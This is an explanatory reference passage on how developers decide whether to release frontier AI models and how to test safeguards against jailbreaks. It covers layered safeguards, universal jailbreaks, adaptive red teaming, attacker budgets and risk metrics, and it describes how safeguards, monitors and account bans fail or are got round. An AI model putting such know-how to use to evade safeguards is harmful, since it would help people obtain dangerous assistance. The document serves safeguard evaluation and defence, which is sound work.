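# Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model when attackers will try to break its safeguards

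## Release decisions and the safeguards they rest on

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. Before people outside the company can use one, its developer makes a release decision, which covers whether to offer the model, to whom, and in what form. A model that can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol for a vaccine researcher can do the same for someone who intends harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. Some users will try to break them, so whoever approves the release has to judge beforehand how well the safeguards will withstand those attempts.

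The choice is wider than yes or no. A developer can:

- offer the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, while the model itself stays on the developer's computers (a "hosted" model);
- offer it only to vetted users, or give those users a less restricted version. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exempts some customers from its output filters after checking by hand that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its information secure;
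- publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it;
- delay the release while it strengthens the safeguards or tests them for longer;
- withhold the model, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did with GPT-6.1 Astra, a case that appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Publishing the weights differs from other release options because the developer cannot undo it. Anyone can copy and redistribute an open model, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a safety argument for one needs more foresight. If a hosted model's safeguards fail, the developer can add a filter the next day, restrict access or switch the model off.

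A model's safety can therefore be judged only for a specific deployment configuration, meaning the model together with the safeguards, tools and access rules that apply to a group of users. One model can have several configurations. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code for the user, it was also preparing a programme for vetted life-science customers. They would get detailed answers to dual-use questions (those with both medical and harmful applications), but requests for help with weapons would stay blocked.

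### Four layers around a hosted model

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes the usual layers in unusual detail.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests or answer them only in general terms that cannot be acted on. This training changes how the model tends to respond but does not give it a fixed rule, so the model may still answer dangerous requests unlike those in its training data.

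Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's output and block what looks dangerous. OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out anything biological, then a slower reasoning model to judge whether that content was dangerous. Anthropic uses a comparable system, trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Classifiers miss dangerous content that resembles ordinary science, and tightening them blocks more acceptable content. On OpenAI's hard test set, about a third of what the reasoning model flagged was acceptable, and in live use each such error leaves a legitimate user without an answer.

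OpenAI measured these two layers separately before launch:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI tested it on | Share handled safely, or caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Challenging prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.879 |
| Refusal training | Hard prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 |
| First classifier (is this biology?) | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 0.960 |
| Second classifier (is it dangerous?) | Past jailbreaks and borderline cases | 0.838 |

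Multiplying the failure rates of the separate safeguards doesn't reliably show how many dangerous requests would get past all of them. Training fails on 12.1% of the experts' prompts, and the classifiers in sequence catch about 80% (0.960 × 0.838), which would let about 2.4% through. But that figure holds only if the layers fail independently and their rates were measured on the same material. The test sets here were different, and an attacker looks for the input that beats every layer at once.

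Account checks apply to users rather than individual messages. They include vetting before access, bans for users who seek dangerous content, and measures against banned users who return. OpenAI tried its process on two days of its testers' traffic, and staff reviewed and banned every tester active in that period. This is encouraging evidence that the process can catch people who generate a lot of suspicious traffic, but weaker evidence that it would catch someone who spreads a few careful questions over several accounts. OpenAI lists that tactic and the takeover of other people's accounts among the vulnerabilities it expects attackers to try.

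Monitoring, the last layer, looks for failures after they happen. Anthropic runs slower and more powerful classifiers over past conversations, pays outsiders who report serious jailbreaks, and contracts with firms that watch forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Monitoring can't take back an answer that a user already has, but it helps when harm takes time. In its model of a biological attack, OpenAI assumes that the attacker would have to keep probing and using the system for weeks or months.

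Adding layers does not always add independent chances to stop an attack. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent before launch and found three weaknesses that got past some layers but not all. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a single compromise there might undo much of the rest. Most of these layers also work only while the developer controls access to the model. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring do not constrain someone who steals the weights or downloads published ones. Only refusal training stays with the model, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes the result.

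### Jailbreaks, and two ways of testing for them

The terms are easiest to learn from a harmless example. Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and instructs it never to reveal any of the hundred recipes in the bakery's book.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A customer who gets the shortbread recipe by wording the request as a riddle has found one. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works across most harmful requests in a domain. An example is a fixed paragraph that the customer can paste above any request and that yields eighty of the hundred recipes. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks because the most serious harms take many steps. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the large developers, contrasts a one-off bad answer with a repeatable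 way to get harmful and accurate information. Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

Organizations use different criteria for a "universal" jailbreak, so two reports of finding one may describe quite different things. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI report, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). In its reward scheme, OpenAI asks for one strategy that climbs a "ladder" of several steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes a sliding scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the draft scores scope from zero, for a jailbreak that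 works on one action or target, to three, for one that carries over to at least two unrelated categories of attack.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguards fail in a given test. These two shares can differ. If a customer sends the bakery's chatbot 1,000 messages to try to get its 100 recipes, and 20 messages each obtain a different recipe, the rate is 2% of attempts but 20% of recipes.

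A static test uses attacks that the tester fixed in advance. The bakery might send the same 500 messages every month and count the leaks. In adaptive red teaming, people or programs study the safeguards and change their attacks according to what happens: the bakery hires two people for a week to read each refusal, work out what set it off, and try something else. The dividing line is feedback, not complexity. As Timm and colleagues draw it, a conversation of several turns is still static if the later messages are fixed, and so is an attack that another AI model rewrites, provided that this model never sees the target's response. (They say "dynamic" where this reference says "adaptive".)

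### From incapability to safeguards

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under this approach, already used in nuclear power and aviation, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues thought developers of the systems of the day could argue that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophe. This was the usual argument for release in 2024, and it did not depend on how hard a model's safeguards were to break. For much more dangerous systems, they thought, developers would have to argue that effective safeguards were in place, or that the model would not use its capabilities for catastrophic harm.

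Goemans and colleagues call the argument from incapability an "inability" argument and work through an example for cyberattacks. The developer picks the easiest routes to harm, such as an AI system helping a technical non-expert perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It turns each route into testable tasks and, setting aside the model's safeguards, checks whether the model could provide that help. If the model fails, the developer infers that it can't enable the harder routes either. The argument doesn't depend on preventing jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can't extract dangerous capabilities that the model lacks. But the tests set only a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or extra tools may draw out more than the testers saw.

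This argument no longer holds once a model reaches a capability threshold, which describes something the model could help a person do. The developer then owes stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set such thresholds, though developers have revised some of those policies since. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice, someone with a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold concerns uplift, which is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of causing harm above what other available tools allow. The harms at issue are what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost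 the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Models approached these thresholds gradually. OpenAI had already described its deep research system, before safeguards were applied, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the choice as a bias towards caution where the company was unsure.

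Two months later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology on similar grounds. The evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the specialist literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who tried a version without refusals thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could also set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold, but that a series of small gains could add up to a crossing. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

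Doubt about a model's capability is enough to trigger the precautionary rating, and such doubt arises easily. Once the rating applies, the developer must show that the safeguards work. OpenAI made the strong claim that, with its safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model. That claim is only as reliable as the evidence on what attackers can do.

OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary rating in biology, and by December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the threshold above High, "Critical", which covers capabilities that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm.

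### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

The ChatGPT agent launch also shows why the new argument is hard to make. In a static test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into disallowed requests, and the model responded safely in 98.7% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the category. Meanwhile, the UK government's AI Security Institute was attacking the biological safeguards adaptively. It found seven universal attacks over four rounds, with OpenAI patching between rounds, though the system card does not quantify "universal". The institute began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI patched all seven.

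The two results are not directly comparable. The static test covered crime, violence, hate and sexual content but not biology, and the institute, unlike an outsider, could read the monitor's private reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. Even so, nobody could have predicted the seven attacks from the 99% score.

Part of the reason is that small chances add up over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. Repeating a prompt that the safeguards reliably block may never succeed, and each try adds to the risk of a ban. But an attacker who learns from refusals has better odds with practice, and once they have a universal jailbreak, most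 of their further requests succeed.

OpenAI's trial with novices has a similar limit. It gave contractors without a biology background hour-long quizzes on making two dangerous agents. They averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and an hour-long quiz is a poor substitute for the weeks or months that OpenAI's threat model assumes.

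OpenAI conceded that unknown universal jailbreaks might surface after launch. It judged the risk acceptable because they would be hard to find, because people who looked for them might lose their accounts, and because it expected to discover and fix the ones that became public. These are claims about effort and time, and a pass rate on fixed prompts is poor evidence for any of them. Davies reports that jailbreaking has succeeded on every frontier model his team has tested, but that it now takes far more work than before. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much work a jailbreak takes and which attackers have the resources to do it.

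## Stating the claim and the attacker it covers

Before testing begins, a developer has to write down who might attack the model, what resources they would have, and which result would count against the release. Otherwise, no test could disprove the claim that "the model is safe". If testers took a month to break the safeguards, the developer could say that no real attacker would spend that long, and if they took an afternoon, it could say that the answers they got were harmless.

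Stating the claim and the attacker it covers is the first of five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A company may start from a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks. AISI suggests turning the rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Evidence can disprove a claim that the safeguards meet this requirement, which isn't true of a rule, because a user who carries out an attack shows that the safeguards failed. AISI also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make.

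No safeguard is likely to meet the standard of "must prevent" if it is taken literally. A scoped risk claim is weaker and more exact. It is a claim that a specific attacker with a specific budget is unlikely to cause a specific harm through a specific deployment in a stated period.

### The parts of a scoped claim

Take an invented example, "model M", whose numbers are invented too. Its developer wants to offer it to the public as a hosted model with classifiers, and worries about a severe cyberattack by a small group. It proposes this claim:

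> In the year after release, a small group with 200 hours of skilled work, $20,000 and no access to the weights is unlikely (probability at most *p*) to carry out a severe cyberattack with the help of model M in its public configuration.

Before it sees any results, the developer has to decide whether "severe" means OpenAI's threshold for severe harm or something lower. Nobody will launch a real attack to test the claim, so the developer also has to translate the harm into things that testers can observe. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies set out the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, known as a kill chain, and state the key assumptions and variables behind it. Testers can then try to get working help from M with each step.

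Those testers may do only what the attacker could do within the budget. The group attacking M does not have the weights, so it can reach M only through the public service. The claim doesn't cover anyone who steals the weights. To cover theft, the developer would need separate evidence about its own security.

The claim also covers only one deployment configuration. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that developers report how adequate the safeguards are for each major configuration rather than once per model. If M's developer later gives security firms a version with looser classifiers, it will need a second claim about a different attacker, perhaps someone who has taken over a firm's account. A good result for the public version would be little evidence for that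 second claim. GovAI adds that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring, so a report on each configuration can still miss whole layers of protection.

Without an end date, the claim would become less likely to hold with every month that attackers kept trying. The developer must also decide whether the model's help or the attack itself has to fall within the year. A group might break the safeguards and get help in month eleven, then attack in month fourteen. M's developer counts such an attack against the claim because the help came within the year.

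The word "unlikely" needs a number, since one reader may take it to mean one in three and another one in a thousand. That number, *p*, depends on how much risk the developer will accept. It must also refer to a specific event, which in M's claim is the success of a single such group. If fifty groups each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

Finally, the developer lists events that void the claim. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions changes that can alter a model's risk after testing. Some come from the developer, such as letting users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Others come from outside, such as new software for running models as agents, or new ways around safeguards. M's developer lists four:

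- someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works on M's cyber safeguards;
- someone steals or leaks the weights;
- the developer loosens the classifiers, gives M a new tool or opens fine-tuning;
- a new attack tool greatly cuts the skilled time that a jailbreak takes.

These would mean that the developer's evidence no longer described the situation and that the developer had to look again, though none of them would show that an attack had become likely.

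Test results can now count against the claim. Suppose a team with no more hours, money or access than M's group finds a jailbreak that gives working help with most steps of the attack. If such help were enough for the attack and *p* were 1%, a team like this should succeed at most about once in a hundred tries. The developer could still argue that a group with good instructions would probably fail at the attack itself, but it would then have to rely on evidence about how cyberattacks fail rather than on its safeguards.

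### Rewriting two common claims

M's claim replaces "the model is safe" with a statement that testers can refute and that shows which attackers are excluded. The original wording seemed to cover national intelligence agencies, employees who leak the weights, and people who want help with a biological weapon. The new claim covers none of them. The developer had no evidence about those attackers, so excluding them gives up nothing it could have supported.

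"A 0.5% attack success rate" sounds more precise, and it takes two sentences to replace:

> Testers sent model M's public configuration 2,000 fixed prompts asking for help with the steps of a severe cyberattack, and ten of the prompts got a usable answer. Separately, over the course of a year, a small group that has $20,000 and 200 hours of skilled work, and that can study each refusal and try again, is unlikely (probability at most *p*) to find a jailbreak that works on most of those steps.

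The first sentence specifies what the 0.5% is a share of, which configuration the testers attacked, and what they counted as a success. If the prompts are on record, a reader can also check which ten succeeded, which matters because usable answers on ten different steps would be much worse than ten answers to the same easy question.

The second sentence adds an attacker who learns, and it doesn't follow from the first. A group that sent one prompt every two minutes for 200 hours would send 6,000 prompts, and about 30 would succeed if the success rate stayed at 0.5%. But learning can raise that number and account bans can lower it, so the developer needs adaptive red teaming to support the second sentence.

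### Hours, dollars, queries, accounts and computing power

A developer can express an attacker's budget in several units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hours | Comparing attackers with testers, whose work also comes in hours | How skilled the person is, and how much their tools speed them up |
| Dollars | Adding up unlike things, such as accounts, paid model use and hardware | Things that not everyone can buy, and changes in price |
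| Queries | Counting and capping, since the developer can log each one | The work behind a query, which may be seconds or days |
| Accounts | Showing how bans and identity checks slow an attacker | Any attack on weights that the attacker has downloaded |
| Computing power | Comparing automated attacks with one another | Human ideas and labour |

Skilled hours are the most useful unit for a release decision because they connect test results to risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a developer that red-teams its safeguards, estimates from the results how much effort a malicious user would need to evade them, and uses that estimate to model the risk. The estimate applies to real attackers only if the testers have similar skill.

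Limits on hours and money can also conflict. If M's group could hire a specialist at $100 an hour, its $20,000 would buy another 200 hours, and the group would exceed its stated limit on hours. M's developer therefore specifies that the 200 hours include hired help, and that the money is for accounts, model use, software and computing power. It sets no separate limit on queries or accounts. The number of accounts the group uses depends on how quickly the developer bans them, which the test should measure rather than assume.

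### Work factors and attack potential

Cryptographers mostly measure a system's security by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so an attacker who tries them in turn finds the right one after about 2ᵏ⁻¹ guesses on average. At a billion guesses a second, a 40-bit key lasts about nine minutes and a 128-bit key about 5 × 10²¹ years. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the whole design except the key. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that cryptographers traditionally consider whether a break is feasible on a realistic budget, not just whether it is possible.

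A language model's safeguards have no calculable work factor, because nobody can count the wordings that would get past them. A developer can only observe how much effort its testers needed, and a better method of attack may suddenly reduce that effort. A successful attack also spreads more easily than a stolen key, which opens only the systems that use it, because anyone can paste in a published universal jailbreak.

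Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Its evaluation manual, the CEM, scores an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how freely the attacker can get at the product) and equipment. The total is called the "attack potential". *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) explains that the developer states the attack potential it assumes attackers have, and the evaluator tests whether the product resists an attacker of that strength.

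GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from a standards body for secure devices, gives the lowest and highest scores on the scales. Elapsed time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for multiple experts, knowledge from 0 for public to 11 for critical, and window of opportunity from 0 for unlimited to 10 for difficult.

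Suppose M's group is five people, whom the evaluator cautiously counts as multiple experts. They know only what is public and can use M as freely as any customer. If each works one forty-hour week, the group uses its 200 hours and scores 1 for time, 8 for expertise, 0 for knowledge and 0 for access, a total of 9 before any points for equipment. If they spread the same 200 hours over seven months and the evaluator counts calendar time, the time score rises to 19 and the total to 27. A claim that gives only hours therefore leaves out calendar time, which Common Criteria evaluators consider important, but a deadline alone doesn't show how much labour the group puts in. M's developer allows the group to spread its hours over the year as it likes.

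In the smartcard industry's refinement of the score, described in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators score finding an attack and exploiting it separately, then add the points. They do this because exploitation can become much easier once someone has put a script online. This approach also suits jailbreaks, since a universal jailbreak might take 200 hours to find and a minute to use.

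The borrowed numbers should not be taken too seriously, though, because AI models would need their own adaptation of the five factors. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the factors to one type of secure system, notes that other fields have made their own adaptations. GlobalPlatform lists several ways connected devices differ from smartcards. Makers of connected devices often patch them, remote attacks matter more than physical ones, an attack that scales is "catastrophic", and the existing methods barely cover attacks made in several parts. All four points apply to a hosted model.

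### Describing the attacker

A points total can hide what kind of attacker it describes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, keeps six attributes of the attacker separate and divides each into four or five tiers. A profile assigns a tier, or a range of tiers, to each attribute. The last column below gives an invented profile of M's group.

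| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | Model M's group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI models) | Writes prompts in existing interfaces; redefines what is possible | Expert: can alter the weights of open models, though not M's |
| Prior domain knowledge (of the harmful field) | None; intuitive mastery | Educated: can plan an attack but has little practice |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster; a lasting institution | Group: four to twelve people under informal leadership |
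| Operational infrastructure (what it already has) | Public resources; large permanent facilities | General: public resources only |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Low ($1,000 to $50,000) |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | Enduring: up to a year |

Filling in the table shows that "200 skilled hours" is ambiguous, because the group could be skilled at breaking AI safeguards or at breaking into computer networks. Its skill with safeguards determines how soon it gets past M's, and its skill with networks determines how much it still needs M afterwards. M's developer means skill at breaking safeguards, which lets it compare the group's hours with those of a red team.

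A single label such as "moderately capable" is not enough to describe an attacker, because it might cover both of Zhang's sample profiles. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone for months on less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, more money, less knowledge of its target and about a week to work. Zhang would test how well a model helps the student plan and how well it fills gaps in the criminals' knowledge.

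Company policies are often vaguer than this. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the published safety policies of twelve developers. The most specific came from Magic, a developer of coding models, whose 2024 policy described a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft's policy referred to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. Without a stated attacker, an evaluator has no basis in the policy for deciding whether to give a model five tries at a task or a hundred.

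According to Zhang, the second of five attacker classes defined by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, is one proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. M's group has twice the money and several people. Its budget is also realistic for a violent plot, since nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in Western Europe covered by a study that Zhang uses to set the financial tiers cost less than $50,000. The evidence is thinner for expensive operations. For cyberattacks, Zhang bases the time tiers partly on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed, not on how long they prepared. The tiers are not a measure of danger, and the taxonomy is most useful as a checklist for spotting omissions.

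### Risk against computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea of a work factor to jailbreaks by plotting risk against computing power. They object that the usual attack success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. If one model is jailbroken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both score 100% in a test that allows ten.

They run an attack on a set of harmful requests and allow it up to *λ* queries for each. *R*(*λ*) is the share of requests on which it has succeeded by then. *C*(*λ*) is the average computing power that it has used per request, including the requests on which it failed. The risk-compute curve plots *R* against *C* as *λ* rises from one to ten. The compute-to-50%-risk metric is the point at which the curve first reaches one half:

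*C*₅₀ = min { *C*(*λ*) : *R*(*λ*) ≥ 0.5 }

As an invented example, suppose an attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after two queries, at an average cost of 8 units, and on 55% after four queries, at an average cost of 14 units. Then *C*₅₀ is 14. If the attack never succeeds on half of the requests, Ehghaghi and colleagues set the metric to infinity.

One study tested three families of attack on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using 200 harmful requests. A gradient-based search, which needs the model's weights, took about 400 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk (one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations). An attack in which a second AI model rewrites the prompts took about 39 TFLOPs, and one that uses ready-made templates took about 23. Within ten queries, the gradient-based search succeeded on 73% of requests, the rewriting attack on 97% and the template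 attack on 94%.

An attacker can choose the cheapest method, so the developer should focus mostly on the lowest attack cost. A model's strength against an expensive attack may be a poor guide to its strength against a cheap one. Between the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study and the 7B version, the cost of the gradient-based attack rose about twentyfold, but that of the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. Cost also varies with the type of harm. Within a single model, it differed by up to about five times between categories, so an average over all harms could mislead a developer whose claim concerns cyberattacks.

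The study also bears on one term in M's claim, that the attacker lacks the weights. Without them, M's group can't run the gradient-based attack on M, but it could run the attack on an open model and try the result on M. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with a small open model and a larger one that stood in for a closed target, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests within ten queries, and its success rate never came near half. They tested only one pair of small models, but the result suggests that keeping the weights secret removes an option from the attacker.

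The figures have serious limits as a guide to M. The models had at most eight billion parameters, the experiments included no outside classifiers or account bans, and none of the attacks was tailored to a particular defence. A score of infinity means only that the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten queries. One model with that score against the rewriting attack still complied with 42% of requests.

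Most importantly, the metric omits human labour. It counts the operations that run a template but not the time spent devising it. The attacks also needed very little computing power. The gradient-based runs took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request, and the other attacks took under twenty seconds. A group with $20,000 could easily afford that. M's group is limited by its people's time and the survival of its accounts, so M's developer would learn more by plotting the same curve against hours of skilled labour.

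### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that safety depends on the context in which someone uses a model, and that the model usually lacks access to that context. For example, a phishing email is malicious because of the web page or attachment behind it. The model has no access to either, so to refuse phishing emails it would have to refuse to write any emails. They make a similar argument about bioweapons, where most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology and the hard part is the laboratory work. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. For other misuse, they would put most defences where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners.

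Part of this argument supports scoped claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a safety question is meaningless without a context, and specifying the attacker and the deployment configuration provides one. Older branches of engineering already limit their claims to a context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, whereas work on frontier AI typically addresses issues beyond any specific application.

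The rest of the argument is a problem for M's developer, because if the group can assemble its attack from answers that look harmless, it doesn't need a jailbreak, and a test that counts only jailbreaks will miss the attack. The claim about M covers any severe cyberattack carried out with M's help, including help that the safeguards were never meant to block. To test that claim, the developer has to ask its testers to achieve the attack itself, and count any help they get from permitted answers. Monitoring may help more than refusals here. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is far easier to detect afterwards, because an analyst can look at hundreds of an account's queries together.

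Their conclusion that safeguards belong mostly outside the model is too sweeping for this decision. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. When a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training is nearly the only safeguard it can still influence. The risks have also grown since their essay appeared. They judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but two years later, as Zhang records, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns.

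### Can a developer scope away the hard cases?

A developer that chooses which attacker its claim covers can choose a weak one. M's developer could allow the group 20 hours instead of 200, find that its testers failed to break the safeguards, and publish a claim that was true but nearly useless.

One remedy is to start from the harm and work back to the attacker. The developer asks who might attempt a severe cyberattack and would need M's help to succeed. A state agency with its own experts probably gains less from M than a group without them, which is a reason to leave states out of the claim about M. That reason is not conclusive, since Zhang reports that in 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that excludes such attackers should say so and explain what else protects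 against them.

Common Criteria offers another remedy. It sorts attack potential into five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. According to guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, an evaluation may cover resistance to Basic attackers only, but the evaluator must then report any remaining weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. Customers therefore learn about weaknesses just beyond the certificate's scope. M's developer could similarly report what its testers achieved with 400 hours as well as with 200. Anyone relying on the claim would want to know if the testers failed at 200 hours but succeeded at 210.

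Zhang also wants developers to set the attacker's profile before the evaluation, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance, and AISI sees value in letting third parties criticise the developer's justification. Both steps help, though a developer can still choose badly. The claim "the model is safe" depends on a choice of attacker too, because somebody tested the model for some number of hours, but the claim doesn't include that number, so readers can't object to it.

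### Why budgets age

Even a fair budget goes out of date, because attackers can do more with the same hours and dollars as tools improve. Suppose that a jailbreak of M takes 600 skilled hours today and the group has 200. If next year's AI tools make the work three times as fast, the group will have enough time to finish it. Zhang includes time tiers of less than a day and less than a week partly because AI may shorten attacks in this way. He also cites AISI research in which models succeeded more often on cyber tasks when they could generate more text, which meant that tests with small text allowances had underestimated what attackers could do. As the price of running models falls, $20,000 pays for a larger allowance.

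Other people's work also reduces the effort an attack takes, since a group that downloads a finished jailbreak needs almost none of its 200 hours. AISI expects the number of people who try to evade a model's safeguards to grow after release, and warns that the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier.

Defences improve too. Developers patch hosted models, and Davies found that jailbreaks now take far more work than they used to. Nobody can know in advance which side will improve faster in a given year, so M's developer defines its budget as 200 hours with the tools available at release. It repeats the tests with current tools during the year and treats the claim as void if they take much less time.

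## Working out how strong the safeguards must be

Model M's developer has not yet chosen a value for *p*, the highest chance it will accept that a group like the one in its claim finds a jailbreak. Red teaming can show how often such groups find one, but to decide what rate is acceptable, the developer needs an estimate of the harm that would follow.

### From hours of red teaming to a level of risk

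*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an estimate for an imaginary developer. The developer has to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less expected harm per year than some threshold, which could be measured in deaths or financial damage. It can't argue that the assistant is incapable, because without safeguards the assistant would give real help with one route to large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and only efforts of more than two weeks count as attempts.

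The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfill the requests, in any order and any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant) and plots each red-teamer's fulfilled requests against the hours they spent evading the safeguards. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. The developer pays them for success and avoids anyone who owns shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer the safeguards to pass.

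Account bans need separate treatment, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and each time adds the hours needed to get a new account to their record. A second team estimates that number by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a new account takes ten hours (an invented figure), a red-teamer who worked for 60 hours and would have lost four accounts is recorded as having spent 100 hours. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

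The next step is an "uplift model", a calculation that turns this effort into risk. It takes seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts expected in a year | Threat experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| *f*(*t*) | How attackers vary in the time they will invest | Threat experts |
| *s*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Threat experts |
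| *s*₁(*t*) | The same chance with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per day when nothing blocks them | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red teaming |

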